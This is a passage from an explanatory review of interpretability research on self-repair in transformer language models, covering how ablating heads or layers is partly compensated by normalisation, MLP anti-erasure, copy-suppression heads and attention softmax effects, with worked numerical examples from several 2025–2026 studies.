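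Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers, which is a drastic edit. Rushing and Nanda wanted to know whether repair also occurs when one removes a single head on ordinary text. They took their text from The Pile, the large mixed collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They used a million tokens for the Pythia models and for GPT-2 small and medium, and fewer for others such as Llama-7B. Their score was the logit of the token that actually came next, and they defined

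self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

where Δlogit is the change in that logit after the ablation and ΔDE is the change in the ablated head's own direct effect. For the head mentioned earlier, which adds 0.5 and costs only 0.2 to remove, this gives −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, or 60% of the loss. Here ΔDE is about −0.5 because the replacement output comes from unrelated text and usually adds about zero to this particular token. If it happened to add 0.1, ΔDE would be −0.4 and the repair only 0.2.

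The sign of the result means little unless one also knows the sign of the head's direct effect:

| Direct effect of the head | Change in logit | Self-repair | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | no repair |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 | partial repair |
| 0.5 | +0.1 | 0.6 | overcorrection |
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 | later components work worse |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | −0.3 | partial repair of a head that wrote against the token |

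Most heads contribute substantially to the prediction of only a few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head had the largest direct effect. They found repair for many heads in the later layers of all the model families they tested. The repair was imperfect, so removing a head usually still lowered the logit a little.

Some of this repair can't come from later layers, because removing heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also produced it. The attention and MLP layers in each block of that model read the same vector, so no attention or MLP layer comes after those heads, and only the final normalisation can compensate for their removal.

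Repair also varied greatly from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 were repaired on average, but on some tokens there was hardly any repair, and on others the logit ended up higher than before the ablation. For heads 23.1 and 20.14, the amount the head added to a token's logit had no clear relation to how much the logit fell when the head was removed. Since 20.14 does add a lot to some tokens' logits, Rushing and Nanda suspect that later components repair it almost completely.

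The researchers had expected single heads to give cleaner results than whole layers, but they did not. A rule such as "late heads recover 70% of their direct effect" does not hold for individual heads. The researchers also avoid giving one overall percentage, because dividing by a small direct effect produces absurd numbers. If a head adds 0.01 to a logit and the logit rises by 0.04 when the head is removed, later layers have added 0.05, which counts as 500% repair.

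This is hard to reconcile with the clear linear trend at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model. The difference is probably partly because that experiment used only factual-recall prompts and measured a whole layer, which averages over many heads. I would not expect the same trend on arbitrary text.

### Overcorrection and model size

Later components can overcorrect for a removed one because no part of the network tracks how much was lost. Each component responds only to its own changed input, and the combined response can be smaller or larger than the loss. Suppose a head that added 0.5 to the answer's logit is removed. If a negative head then writes 0.3 less against the answer and a backup head adds 0.3 more, the logit ends up 0.1 higher than it started. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that the apparent repair is opposition already present in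 the intact model.

The clearest measurements of overcorrection come from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They returned to the IOI task with six Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they zeroed enough of the heads that retrieve the correct name to remove roughly 0.8 of direct contribution to the logit difference. The results are averages over 2,000 new sentences, and the last column follows from the two before it:

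| Model | Direct contribution removed | Change in logit difference | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smallest models overcorrected on average, and the three largest restored less than half of the loss. A second experiment confirms that later heads cause most of the repair in the smallest model. When the team also held that model's backup heads and name-suppressing heads at their ordinary outputs, the same ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.73, nearly the full direct loss.

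Larger models still have backup heads. In the 12B model, holding the selected backup heads at their ordinary outputs increased the damage from 0.58 to 0.88. The response in that model is spread over 34 heads, compared with one in the 1B model. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues suggest that some of these heads' changes may cancel out, but they have not tested this.

The trend with size is fairly convincing for this task, and the OPT models show it too, but it is weaker evidence about repair in general. The Chinchilla model is about as large as Pythia 6.9B, yet its middle layers recovered about 70% of the loss, compared with 32% for Pythia 6.9B. The two experiments differ in the task, the kind of ablation and whether they removed heads or whole layers, and any of these could explain the gap. The largest Pythia model also has only 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

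Repair also occurs when components are damaged but not removed. In the 410M model, rounding the weights of ten retrieval heads to 4 bits with a deliberately crude method reduced the heads' direct contribution by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

### Where repair has not appeared

Rushing and Nanda remark that two common types of head, previous-token heads and induction heads, don't seem to be repaired, though they describe this as anecdotal. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. An induction head uses that information to continue repeated text. For example, if "Mary Smith" occurred earlier and "Mary" comes up again, it predicts "Smith". Rushing and Nanda suggest that models may need these basic operations on every prompt and so have heads dedicated to them.

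The self-repair formula may underestimate self-repair for previous-token heads because it counts only direct effects, and these heads act mostly through later heads. Even if another head fully replaced their function, the formula might measure very little self-repair.

The evidence on induction heads is somewhat better. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports that mean-ablating the five strongest induction heads in each of several models removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit the models normally get from repeated text. The low figures could reflect repair, but other heads may already have been doing the same work. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the damage from removing them plus the damage from separately removing the rest of their group was greater than the damage from removing the whole group at once. If the two sets of heads backed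 each other up, removing the whole group should do more damage than the two separate removals added together, as with the OR gate.

*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tests tabular foundation models by skipping one layer at a time and reading off a prediction after each later layer. These models are transformers that receive one table with labels and predict the missing labels of another. Performance dropped after the skipped layer and then recovered, and the paper concludes that self-repair generally occurs for every layer but the first.

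Performance can also recover without any repair. If the skipped layer was redundant, the later layers could reach the right prediction without changing their outputs. Freezing the later layers at their ordinary outputs distinguishes the two cases. Removing a redundant layer then still lowers performance only slightly, while removing a layer that later layers normally compensate for lowers it a lot.

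A later test, in 2026, used resample ablation to make this comparison on four tabular models and 15 datasets with two possible labels. Each case was one layer on one dataset. Depending on the model, 16% to 78% of cases looked redundant and 0% to 11% looked repaired. No layer came close to the steady compensation at layer 23 of the Chinchilla model. The test covered only four models and one kind of prediction, but its results make it doubtful that repair follows from the transformer architecture alone.

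## Which mechanisms produce the compensation?

Researchers have traced compensation to at least four mechanisms. Two of them, normalisation and the attention softmax, are fixed arithmetic in every transformer. The other two depend on weights that MLP neurons and attention heads learned in training, which may be one reason the amount of compensation varies so much between models. The published percentages are shares of different totals, so they can't be added.

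### Normalisation

If an ablation reduces the norm of the residual stream, the final normalisation divides by a smaller scale, so everything left in the stream has a larger effect on the logits. Rushing and Nanda found that this rescaling accounts for a good part of the compensation, although they had expected attention and MLP layers to account for nearly all of it.

The simplest case is a head in the last layer of a model such as Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer comes after it. Let S be the final scale in the ordinary run (the σ of earlier formulas) and S′ the scale after the ablation. Let w be the unembedding direction of the token, x the final stream and Δh the change in the head's output. The logits before and after are

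logit = w · x / S

logit′ = w · (x + Δh) / S′

The change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, is w · Δh / S. Pulling out a factor of S/S′ gives

logit′ = (S/S′) × (logit + ΔDE)

and subtracting the original logit leaves

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE

Suppose the token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A 2% change in scale restores more than half of the loss because it multiplies the whole logit, not just the head's 0.5. Direct effects are calculated with a frozen scale, so they leave out this recovery, and it appears in the measurements as self-repair.

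The size of the effect depends on the score. Rescaling multiplies every logit by the same factor, so it never changes which token comes first and affects the prediction only by widening the gaps between tokens. With a ratio of 1.02, a gap of 10 logits grows by 0.2, while the average gap of 3.56 between the two names in the IOI task would grow by only 0.07. A positive factor also can't turn a negative contribution into a positive one, so normalisation doesn't explain why head 10.7 in GPT-2 small went from lowering the logit of "Mary" to raising it.

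Removing a head's output h from the residual stream x shortens the stream when h points far enough along x, because the squared length changes from |x|² to |x|² − 2 x · h + |h|². This is likely when the head strongly promotes the next token, because other components are probably promoting it too. Zero ablation distorts the scale most because it puts nothing in place of h. A mean or resampled output restores whatever the head writes on every text, and a resampled output also adds some unrelated content, which lengthens the stream again.

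Rushing and Nanda measured this for head 11.2 in Pythia-160M, which they chose because it shows the effect well. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most, the scale shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. For one head in GPT-2 small, all three ablations changed the scale by similar amounts.

Zeroing a last-layer head can reduce the norm of the residual stream by about 5%. With the numbers above, that would raise the logit by 0.26, even though the head had been adding 0.5 to it. In Pythia-160M, zeroing a last-layer head did raise the logits of some tokens that the head had promoted. So overcorrection can occur even when no component comes after the zeroed head.

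Rushing and Nanda estimated how much normalisation contributes in general by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers, then attributing the rest of the repair to the final normalisation scale. The remainder averaged around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect across many layers of most models. They offer this as a sign that the effect is real and warn against treating it as a precise figure.

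The caution is justified, because the average is hard to interpret. To keep small direct effects from producing extreme percentages, the paper counts negative percentages as 0 and those above 100% as 100. An average of 30% could mean that normalisation restores 30% of the loss on every token, or that it restores all of the loss on 30% of tokens and none on the others. The clipping also hides how far normalisation overcorrected or deepened the loss, so the true average could be higher or lower. In one place, the paper also describes the figure as a share of the self-repair rather than of the direct effect. If later computation restores 60% of a head's direct effect, then 30% of the direct effect is half of the repair.

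Normalisation seems to matter less on some narrow tasks. *Conditional Co-Ablation* looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small by measuring how much more damage each head's removal does once the name movers are gone. This ranks a known backup head above an ordinary head 94% of the time, and 98% of the time when the normalisation scale is frozen. If rescaling had made ordinary heads look like backups, freezing the scale should have made the ranking worse. Ahmad and colleagues later found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they audited in a true-or-false task, though they swapped values instead of deleting them.

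### Anti-erasure by MLP neurons

In the Chinchilla model, late MLP layers lower the logit of the top answer, an effect McGrath and colleagues call erasure. After an ablation, these layers lower that logit less.

Suppose an early component adds x to a logit, and a later one reads that output and adds −0.7x to the same logit. Together they contribute 0.3x. If an experimenter zeroes the early component's output, the later component's contribution also goes to zero. The logit falls by only 0.3x, although the early component's direct effect was x, and the 0.7x difference counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this mechanism anti-erasure.

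This compensation requires the later component to depend on the early one. If both instead depend on a third component further upstream, removing the early component leaves the later one's −0.7x contribution in place, and the logit falls by the full x. A negative direct effect in the intact model is therefore not enough to identify a component that will compensate.

Anti-erasure also has to be told apart from true backup, because a total effect of zero is compatible with either. McGrath and colleagues illustrate this with two toy networks. With an input of 5, they work as follows:

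| Network | Early part, intact | Later part, intact | Output, intact | Later part after removal | Output after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete erasure | 5 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Complete backup | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Removing the early part leaves the output unchanged in both networks. In the first, the early part's contribution never reached the output, while in the second, a replacement takes over. Recording what the later part wrote in the intact run is enough to distinguish the two cases.

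Rushing and Nanda traced the erasure to single neurons. In Pythia-160M, they ablated head 10.11, which comes just before the final MLP layer, and looked at the tokens on which that layer repaired most. For each token, they picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair. Usually this neuron had been lowering the correct token's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP layer as a whole nearly always raised the correct token's logit on these tokens, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the erasure inside it.

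A few neurons do much of the repair. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP layer, which has 11,008 neurons. On more than 40% of the tokens they examined, the top neuron alone restored 10% of the head's direct effect. An equal share of a full repair would be less than 0.01% per neuron. In the models they examined, the top few neurons often restored as much as the entire layer.

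That last comparison somewhat overstates the top neurons' share, because the experimenters chose them by sorting thousands of changes by size, and some of the other changes point the opposite way. If two neurons restore 0.6 and 0.5 of a loss and the rest of the layer takes away 0.7, the layer restores 0.4, and the top two appear to account for more than all of it. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60% of the neurons in the last layer hardly change, while the other 40% make small changes that largely cancel but are substantial in total. In Pythia-410M, the top 1,000 of 4,096 neurons accounted for only about half of the total change when increases and decreases both counted as positive.

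Anti-erasure is also a weaker explanation for Llama-7B than for the smaller models. In GPT-2 small and both Pythia models, the top repairing neurons typically wrote against the correct token before the ablation. In Llama-7B, on average, only the top repairing neuron did so.

The neurons responsible also differ from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of tokens, though the same neurons often recurred within a prompt. Rushing and Nanda suggest a link with suppression neurons, each of which lowers the probability of its own group of related tokens. If that is right, the text determines which neurons take part, and freezing one short list of neurons wouldn't prevent this kind of repair.

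Such opposition extends beyond a few late neurons. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, layers partly reverse what the previous layer wrote, even when nothing is ablated.

### Copy suppression

Attention heads can also write against an earlier prediction. *Copy Suppression* explains how head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative heads in the IOI task, does this in ordinary text. Take the unfinished phrase "All's fair in love and":

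1. Earlier layers predict that the next word is "love", because it has already occurred.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to "love". Its attention depends on which token the stream currently predicts.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The head's weights support this account. In an idealised test with one token at a time, the head received a residual stream that predicted a given token. For 96% of the vocabulary, the head attended more strongly to the predicted token than to any other. For 85% of the vocabulary, attending to a token made that token one of the ten whose logits the head lowered most.

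The researchers then removed everything else the head does, keeping only its attention to the earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly and only the part of its output that lowered those tokens' logits. This preserved 77% of the head's effect on predictions in web text. Few language model components have an explanation that covers so much of their behaviour outside a narrow task.

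Self-repair follows almost automatically. Removing the name movers weakens the model's prediction of "Mary" in the IOI task, so the negative heads attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less. This is anti-erasure again, but how strongly the heads oppose a token depends on how much they attend to it. Because they have to attend to an earlier occurrence of the token, they can only compensate for losing a component that promoted a token already in the text.

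Removing the name movers and adding up the changes in the later attention heads' direct contributions gives the negative heads a 39% share of the repair. This sum excludes repair by MLP layers and normalisation, and it comes from one task in one small model.

When the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, a negative head attends to "Mary" more and lowers its logit, while a backup head attends to "Mary" less and so adds less to its logit. Removing the name movers makes the negative head subtract less and the backup head add more, and both changes raise the logit. The backup heads can't be doing copy suppression, because they raise the logits of the names they attend to.

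It's less clear which part of the name movers' output these heads respond to. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary" by writing along its unembedding direction, but removing the change along that direction from the input of most backup heads made little difference to their response. Something else in the name movers' output must therefore control those heads. Even for head 10.7, the rest of the name movers' output influenced attention slightly more than the unembedding direction did. The account in which a backup head reads the current prediction and attends to that word is therefore incomplete on the task that provides the 39% figure.

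Negative heads can also compensate for one another. If head 10.7 is missing, the token it would have suppressed stays strong, and head 11.10 in the next layer suppresses it more. This compensation lowers the token's logit because it restores a negative contribution.

The researchers found similar heads in GPT-2 medium, and weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. They suspect that the heads are useful because early layers copy words too readily, or because the model would otherwise be overconfident. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Either benefit would explain why training produces such heads even if no component is ever removed.

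### The attention softmax

The fourth mechanism operates inside a single attention head, which computes a score for each earlier token and uses a softmax to turn the scores into attention weights. If an edit removes one token's score, the softmax redistributes that token's weight to the others, mostly to those with the highest scores. When those tokens carry the same information as the removed one, the head's output hardly changes.

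Suppose a head reads the sentiment of a film review and divides nearly all its attention between "superb" and "excellent". Each of them carries a value of 1, and "film" carries 0:

| Scores removed | Weight on "superb" | Weight on "excellent" | Weight on "film" | Head's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.98 |
| "superb" | 0 | 96% | 4% | 0.96 |
| "superb" and "excellent" | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

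Removing either score alone causes a drop of 0.02, but removing both causes a drop of 0.98, so the interaction effect is about −0.94. The head behaves like an OR gate. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) call this attention self-repair in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*.

The softmax's redistribution of attention makes the earlier components that determine where a head attends look unimportant when they are not. This is not quite self-repair in the earlier sense, because an attention score has no direct effect on the logits to restore. If an experimenter removes the head's whole output, the softmax restores none of it.

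Gradients miss these components as well. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as one quantity begins to change, and many methods for finding circuits use gradients as a cheap substitute for ablating every component. Let s(k) be the weight on token k, and g(k) the change in the final logit per unit of that weight. The gradient of the logit with respect to the score of token j is

s(j) × Σ s(k) × (g(j) − g(k))

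where the sum runs over all tokens k other than j. In the example, take the head's output as the logit, so that g(k) is just the value of token k. For "superb" this gives 0.49 × (0.49 × 0 + 0.02 × 1), or about 0.01. Raising the score of "superb" takes weight almost entirely from "excellent", which would have contributed the same, so the gain and the loss cancel. Edin and colleagues prove that this holds generally. If all tokens with substantial weight contribute equally, the gradient of each one's score is close to zero, however much the output depends on them together.

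Their method, GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), leaves the model's ordinary run alone and changes the calculation of gradients in three ways:

- For attention, it recomputes the weights with a softmax at temperature 2, which makes them more even. In the film example, the weight on "film" rises from 2% to 9%. The contrast between "superb" and "film" then counts for more, and the gradient no longer nearly vanishes.
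- For normalisation, it treats the scale as a constant, which removes the first mechanism in this section from the estimate.
- For products of two quantities that depend on the same input, it halves the gradient. If the input is 3 and the model multiplies 4 × 3 by 5 × 3, the product is 180. Setting the input to zero removes all 180, but the ordinary gradient predicts a loss of 360, because it counts the input once through each factor.

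Edin and colleagues tested GIM on a public benchmark that scores circuits of different sizes by how much of the model's performance they keep. The score can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the answer. GIM averaged 2.13 over four models and several tasks, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier method with results on all of them and 0.27 for random circuits. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, patching every connection separately, which is slow, scored slightly higher than GIM (2.30 against 2.24). GIM had no clear advantage over earlier gradient methods on a second measure, which is based on how closely the circuits match the full model. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's main strength is distinguishing helpful components from harmful ones, since the second measure ignores that difference.

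These results provide fairly little evidence about the softmax in particular. Edin and colleagues also removed each of the three changes in turn on a less compute-intensive task, which uses the same gradients to score words in the input. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model answering yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69 on a test of how much the prediction worsens when the top-scoring words are missing. The score fell to 0.36 without the normalisation change and to 0.45 without the halving, but only to 0.68 without the softmax change. The softmax change helped more in some other cases, such as hate-speech detection with a Qwen model, where removing it lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.50. Overall, most of GIM's advantage on this task seems to come from the other two changes.

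The direct evidence for redistribution is better. Edin and colleagues searched among the most important 1% of attention weights for cases where several tokens each had more than 1% of a head's attention and contributed almost equally to the output. They found such cases in every input, with an average of between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset. Removing the two highest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of removing each one separately, as expected for an OR gate.

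The overall effect on a model's behaviour is harder to judge. Each head computes a new set of attention weights at every token, so a model with 500 heads computes 50,000 sets for a 100-token passage. A few hundred cases are a small fraction of these, but they could still be important, since the search covered only influential weights. GIM also assumes that an upstream edit always changes all the similar scores together, which Edin and colleagues concede is naive. If an edit affects only the score of "superb", the ordinary gradient is correctly small and GIM overestimates the effect.

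## Is compensation a response to damage or something layers always do?

Most of the self-repair mechanisms traced so far don't depend on the model detecting a loss, although the term suggests they do. Normalisation divides by whatever scale the stream has, and head 10.7 in GPT-2 small suppresses repeated words whether or not a name mover has been removed. Perhaps later components do the same thing in every run, and an ablation only makes it visible. Or some components may stay idle until an earlier one fails.

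The difference matters to anyone who edits a model in several places. Experimenters can measure a response that layers always produce in the intact model and use it to predict what a second edit will do, but they can find a backup that is normally inactive only by triggering it.

### Why would training produce repair?

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on runs without ablations, so any mechanism that repairs the damage from an ablation must have developed for some other reason.

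Dropout during training would favor networks with spare components, but it isn't necessary for repair. McGrath and colleagues found repair in the Chinchilla model, which was trained without dropout and without stochastic depth or layer dropout, two related methods that disable whole layers at random. Components might also fail in training for other reasons, for instance because a weight update damages one, and a network with spares would then lose less performance. This is speculation, and such failures would have to be fairly common, because a spare that does nothing in ordinary runs doesn't lower the loss, so training doesn't reinforce it.

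Iterative inference avoids this problem because it gives the spare a function of its own. On this hypothesis, which Rushing and Nanda call speculative, the residual stream holds an estimate of the final answer, and each layer reduces the remaining error. Suppose several heads can copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The earliest one copies the name and also writes a signal that the name has been copied, which keeps the later heads inactive. If an experimenter removes the earliest head, the signal never appears and the next head copies the name, without any component needing information about the damage.

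Two experiments support this account. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. This edit is drastic because it zeroes everything the layers in between had written, but the result suggests that both groups of heads respond to the same cue. They also added a head's own output back into its input. Head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium then contributed less to the correct token, and the drop grew with the amount added, as expected if the output indicates that the task is already complete. However, other heads contributed more when they received their own output, which is hard to describe as reducing an error.

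Self-repair also seems to be absent for induction heads and previous-token heads, which is evidence against the hypothesis. Some tasks also depend on different heads acting in a fixed order. In the IOI task, for example, the S-inhibition heads pass on which name to avoid before the name movers copy the other one, and a later layer can't easily replace a missing head. Rushing and Nanda conclude that many heads probably don't work iteratively.

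Finally, repair could be an accident of the method. An ablation can produce a combination of activations that no input would produce, and training never shaped what the model does in such a state. Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair had a purpose, but changed their minds after finding that normalisation causes part of it. They suspect that other cases will be equally uninteresting, and recommend either freezing the normalisation scale or avoiding zero ablation, to keep the model closer to its usual range. But normalisation explains only part of the effect, and ablation can't explain why layers oppose each other in unedited runs.

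### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that compensation has a single cause, a response that is already active before any ablation. They tested four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, on true-or-false questions. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted, such as the sport an athlete plays. For each model, they kept the pairs in which it classified both statements correctly, about 480 to 600 pairs. The score was the verdict margin, the average logit of the right answer's tokens ("True", "true" and so on) minus that of the wrong answer's.

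In each model, one or two MLP neurons carry much of the verdict. Giving these core neurons the activations they have on the partner statement lowers the margin by 53% to 57%. Between the normal run and this full swap there is a continuous range. If a core neuron has activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then a dose λ sets the neuron to

m + λ (a − a′) / 2

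A dose of 1 is the normal run, a dose of 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and a dose of −1 is the full swap. Any other replacement value v is also a dose, namely

λ = 2 (v − m) / (a − a′)

Suppose a neuron has activation 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, and averages 2 over the dataset. The common ablations then give these doses:

| Replacement value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
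|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero ablation) | −2 | 2 |
| 2 (mean ablation) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (resampled from another true statement) | 1 | −1 |
| 1 (resampled from another false statement) | −1 | 1 |

Zeroing this neuron on the false statement doubles the signal that the ablation was supposed to remove. Mean ablation looks better here, but it can badly distort the signal when the two activations are close together. If they are 2.6 and 2.4, replacing the first with the neuron's average activation of 2 gives a dose of −5, and Ahmad and colleagues found doses of that size in their data. With resampling, the dose depends on which replacement the experimenter draws. These differences in dose could cause some of the variation that looks like noise in studies of self-repair.

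To see how later units respond, the team held the core at each dose and measured a unit's contribution. They replaced the unit's activation with the one it has on the partner statement, at the same dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right answer. Their proposed law is

E = own + γλ

where E is the contribution, own is the part that doesn't depend on the dose, and γ is the strength of the unit's response to the core. A unit with negative γ is a counterweight, which opposes the core's signal. A unit with positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on.

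The strongest counterweight in the Qwen model is neuron 13033 in layer 27, with own = −1.79 and γ = −1.16. Under the law, its contribution is −2.95 in the normal run, −1.79 at the midpoint and −0.63 after a full swap. The measured values are close, at −2.9 in the normal run and −0.5 after a full swap. The neuron opposes the right answer throughout, but less strongly when the core's signal is removed. An experimenter who removed that signal would see the change in the neuron offset 1.16 of the loss, and might call that self-repair.

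Ahmad and colleagues chose the later units from the weights alone, picking ones that strongly raise or lower the logits of words such as "true", "wrong" or "fake". The core could reach 81 of them. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights while 16 were relays. Such a slope indicates that a unit responds to the dose, but the response may not be a straight line. The ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to units chosen in this way, so it doesn't show that most neurons in a language model are counterweights.

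### Would an idle backup look different?

An idle backup should produce a different curve from a permanent counterweight. Here are the contributions of two imaginary units, one of which switches on only once the core's signal has gone:

| Dose | Counterweight | Idle backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal run) | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

After a full swap, both units support the right answer by 0.4, so an experimenter who looked only at the edited run could not tell them apart.

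Ahmad and colleagues fitted a line to each real unit at doses 1, 0 and −1, then measured the unit at the two half doses. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model, and typically missed by about 9% of a unit's range. This is weaker evidence for a straight line than it sounds, because the half doses lie between the fitted ones and any smooth curve should predict them fairly well. They also report that a curve with a squared term predicted the half doses better than the line did. Even for the idle backup in the table, a line fitted at the same three doses misses the half doses by only 8% of the backup's range.

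The units' contributions in the normal run are better evidence, because an idle backup should contribute nothing there. The Qwen neuron lowers the margin by 2.9 in that run, and the strongest counterweight in Gemma lowers it by 1.4 on true statements and 0.7 on false ones, so both are clearly active before any edit to the core. The case is much less clear in Llama, where the strongest counterweight contributes only about −0.05 and many of the others are close to zero.

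The amount of compensation varies just as much. Over a full swap, the strongest counterweight restores about 1.6 logits in Gemma, but the margin still falls by 2.6. In Llama, it restores 0.07 logits and the margin falls by 2.1. A law can describe a unit's behavior well even when the unit repairs little of the damage.

Two further results suggest that the slopes are a property of the network rather than an artifact of how Ahmad and colleagues measured them. The same leading units respond in the models before instruction tuning. The size of a unit's slope also correlates with how closely the direction the core writes matches the directions the unit reads (rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82). The match doesn't predict the slope's sign, so an intervention is still needed to tell whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay.

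In the three models with two core neurons, changing both together moved the later units more than changing either one alone. At low doses, the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the excess to the signal that one core neuron still carries while the experimenter holds the other fixed. A sum of separate linear responses to each core neuron would have no interaction effect, so the law must be extended to predict combined edits.

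### The same test on the IOI task

These results cover only one kind of question and a single answer token. For a second test, Ahmad and colleagues returned to GPT-2 small and the IOI task. They treated name mover heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and replaced their outputs, to varying degrees, with those from the same sentence with the two names exchanged. Ten heads of the known circuit are in later layers and could respond to the change.

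Seven of the ten heads followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup heads. Head 10.7 responded most strongly, with a slope of −0.89 compared with −0.13 for the next head. This fits the copy suppression account.

Head 11.10, the other negative head, at first had a curved response. It reads the core largely through head 10.7, and while head 10.7 was free to respond, it absorbed most of the change that would otherwise have reached head 11.10. When the team included head 10.7 in the swap, a straight line explained 97% of the variance in head 11.10's response, up from 41%, and its slope almost quadrupled. A simple response can therefore look complicated if an intermediate component is free to respond.

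The remaining two heads, 10.1 and 10.6, hardly responded, although Wang and colleagues had counted both as backups. One possible reason is that the name movers still copy a name after a swap, just the wrong one, so a head that activates only when no name has been copied would stay inactive at every dose. Iterative inference predicts this kind of backup. The flat results are uncertain, however, because all ten heads had reliable slopes with another choice of reference values.

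The true-or-false experiments have a similar limitation. Every dose between 1 and −1 gives a core neuron an activation between two values that occur in normal runs. Beyond −1 the responses level off and the law fails. If zero lies outside the range between those two values, as it does for the neuron with activations 3 and 1, the law does not cover deleting the neuron. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a unit could be inactive in the normal run and switch on only under ablation, and that their results don't rule this out. Their claim to have found the single explanation of self-repair is therefore too strong.

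### Layers that oppose each other in unedited runs

Patrawala and colleagues looked for layers that oppose each other in runs without any edits. For about 100,000 tokens, they recorded what each layer adds to the residual stream and compared these additions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors. In the Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 families, adjacent layers averaged about −0.2, and some pairs reached −0.4.

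If both outputs have the same length, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second layer cancels a fifth of what the first one wrote. That is much further from zero than chance would explain, since two unrelated vectors with 4,096 entries would rarely have a similarity beyond ±0.03. Layers further apart did not oppose each other on average. The pattern was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent from GPT-2 and the Phi models.

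The opposition develops during pretraining. In OLMo 7B it was missing after 5% of training, began to appear by 21% (about half a trillion tokens), and then strengthened and spread to more layers. So the transformer architecture alone doesn't produce it.

Two layers' outputs can be correlated because both layers react to the same earlier input. To test whether one layer responds to another, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of a layer's output the next layer received, from none to double the usual amount. The next layer's opposition to that output grew almost in proportion to the amount it received. When it received none, it often wrote in the same direction as the missing vector. This looks like self-repair, in which a later layer replaces what was removed, though the researchers warn that it may be a separate effect and that such extreme edits put the model in unnatural states.

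In their interpretation, one layer writes candidate features and the next removes the ones that don't fit the context. For example, at the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", a layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer, with more context from attention, would remove the wrong ones.

As support for the propose-and-reject hypothesis, Patrawala and colleagues calculated how a layer responds to a small push along different directions. For the fifty directions that contributed most to the previous layer's output at a token, the responses formed two groups. In one, the layer added about −1 times the push, erasing it. In the other, it added about half the push again in the same direction. This suggests that the layer selects among directions, since weakening everything equally would produce only one group. But the fifty directions may account for as little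 as 15% of the variance of the previous layer's output, and the researchers say they did not explicitly test the hypothesis.

### Opposition that ignores content

*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) tested this by measuring how much a layer writes in the direction of the previous layer's output, both in the normal run and with that output removed from the layer's input. In Llama-3.2-1B, a layer writes 0.257 times that output's length in the same direction when the output is missing, and −0.245 times when it is present. The paper calls this reduction of 0.502 damping.

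If the response is roughly a straight line, the amount a layer writes along the previous output is

0.257 − 0.502 s

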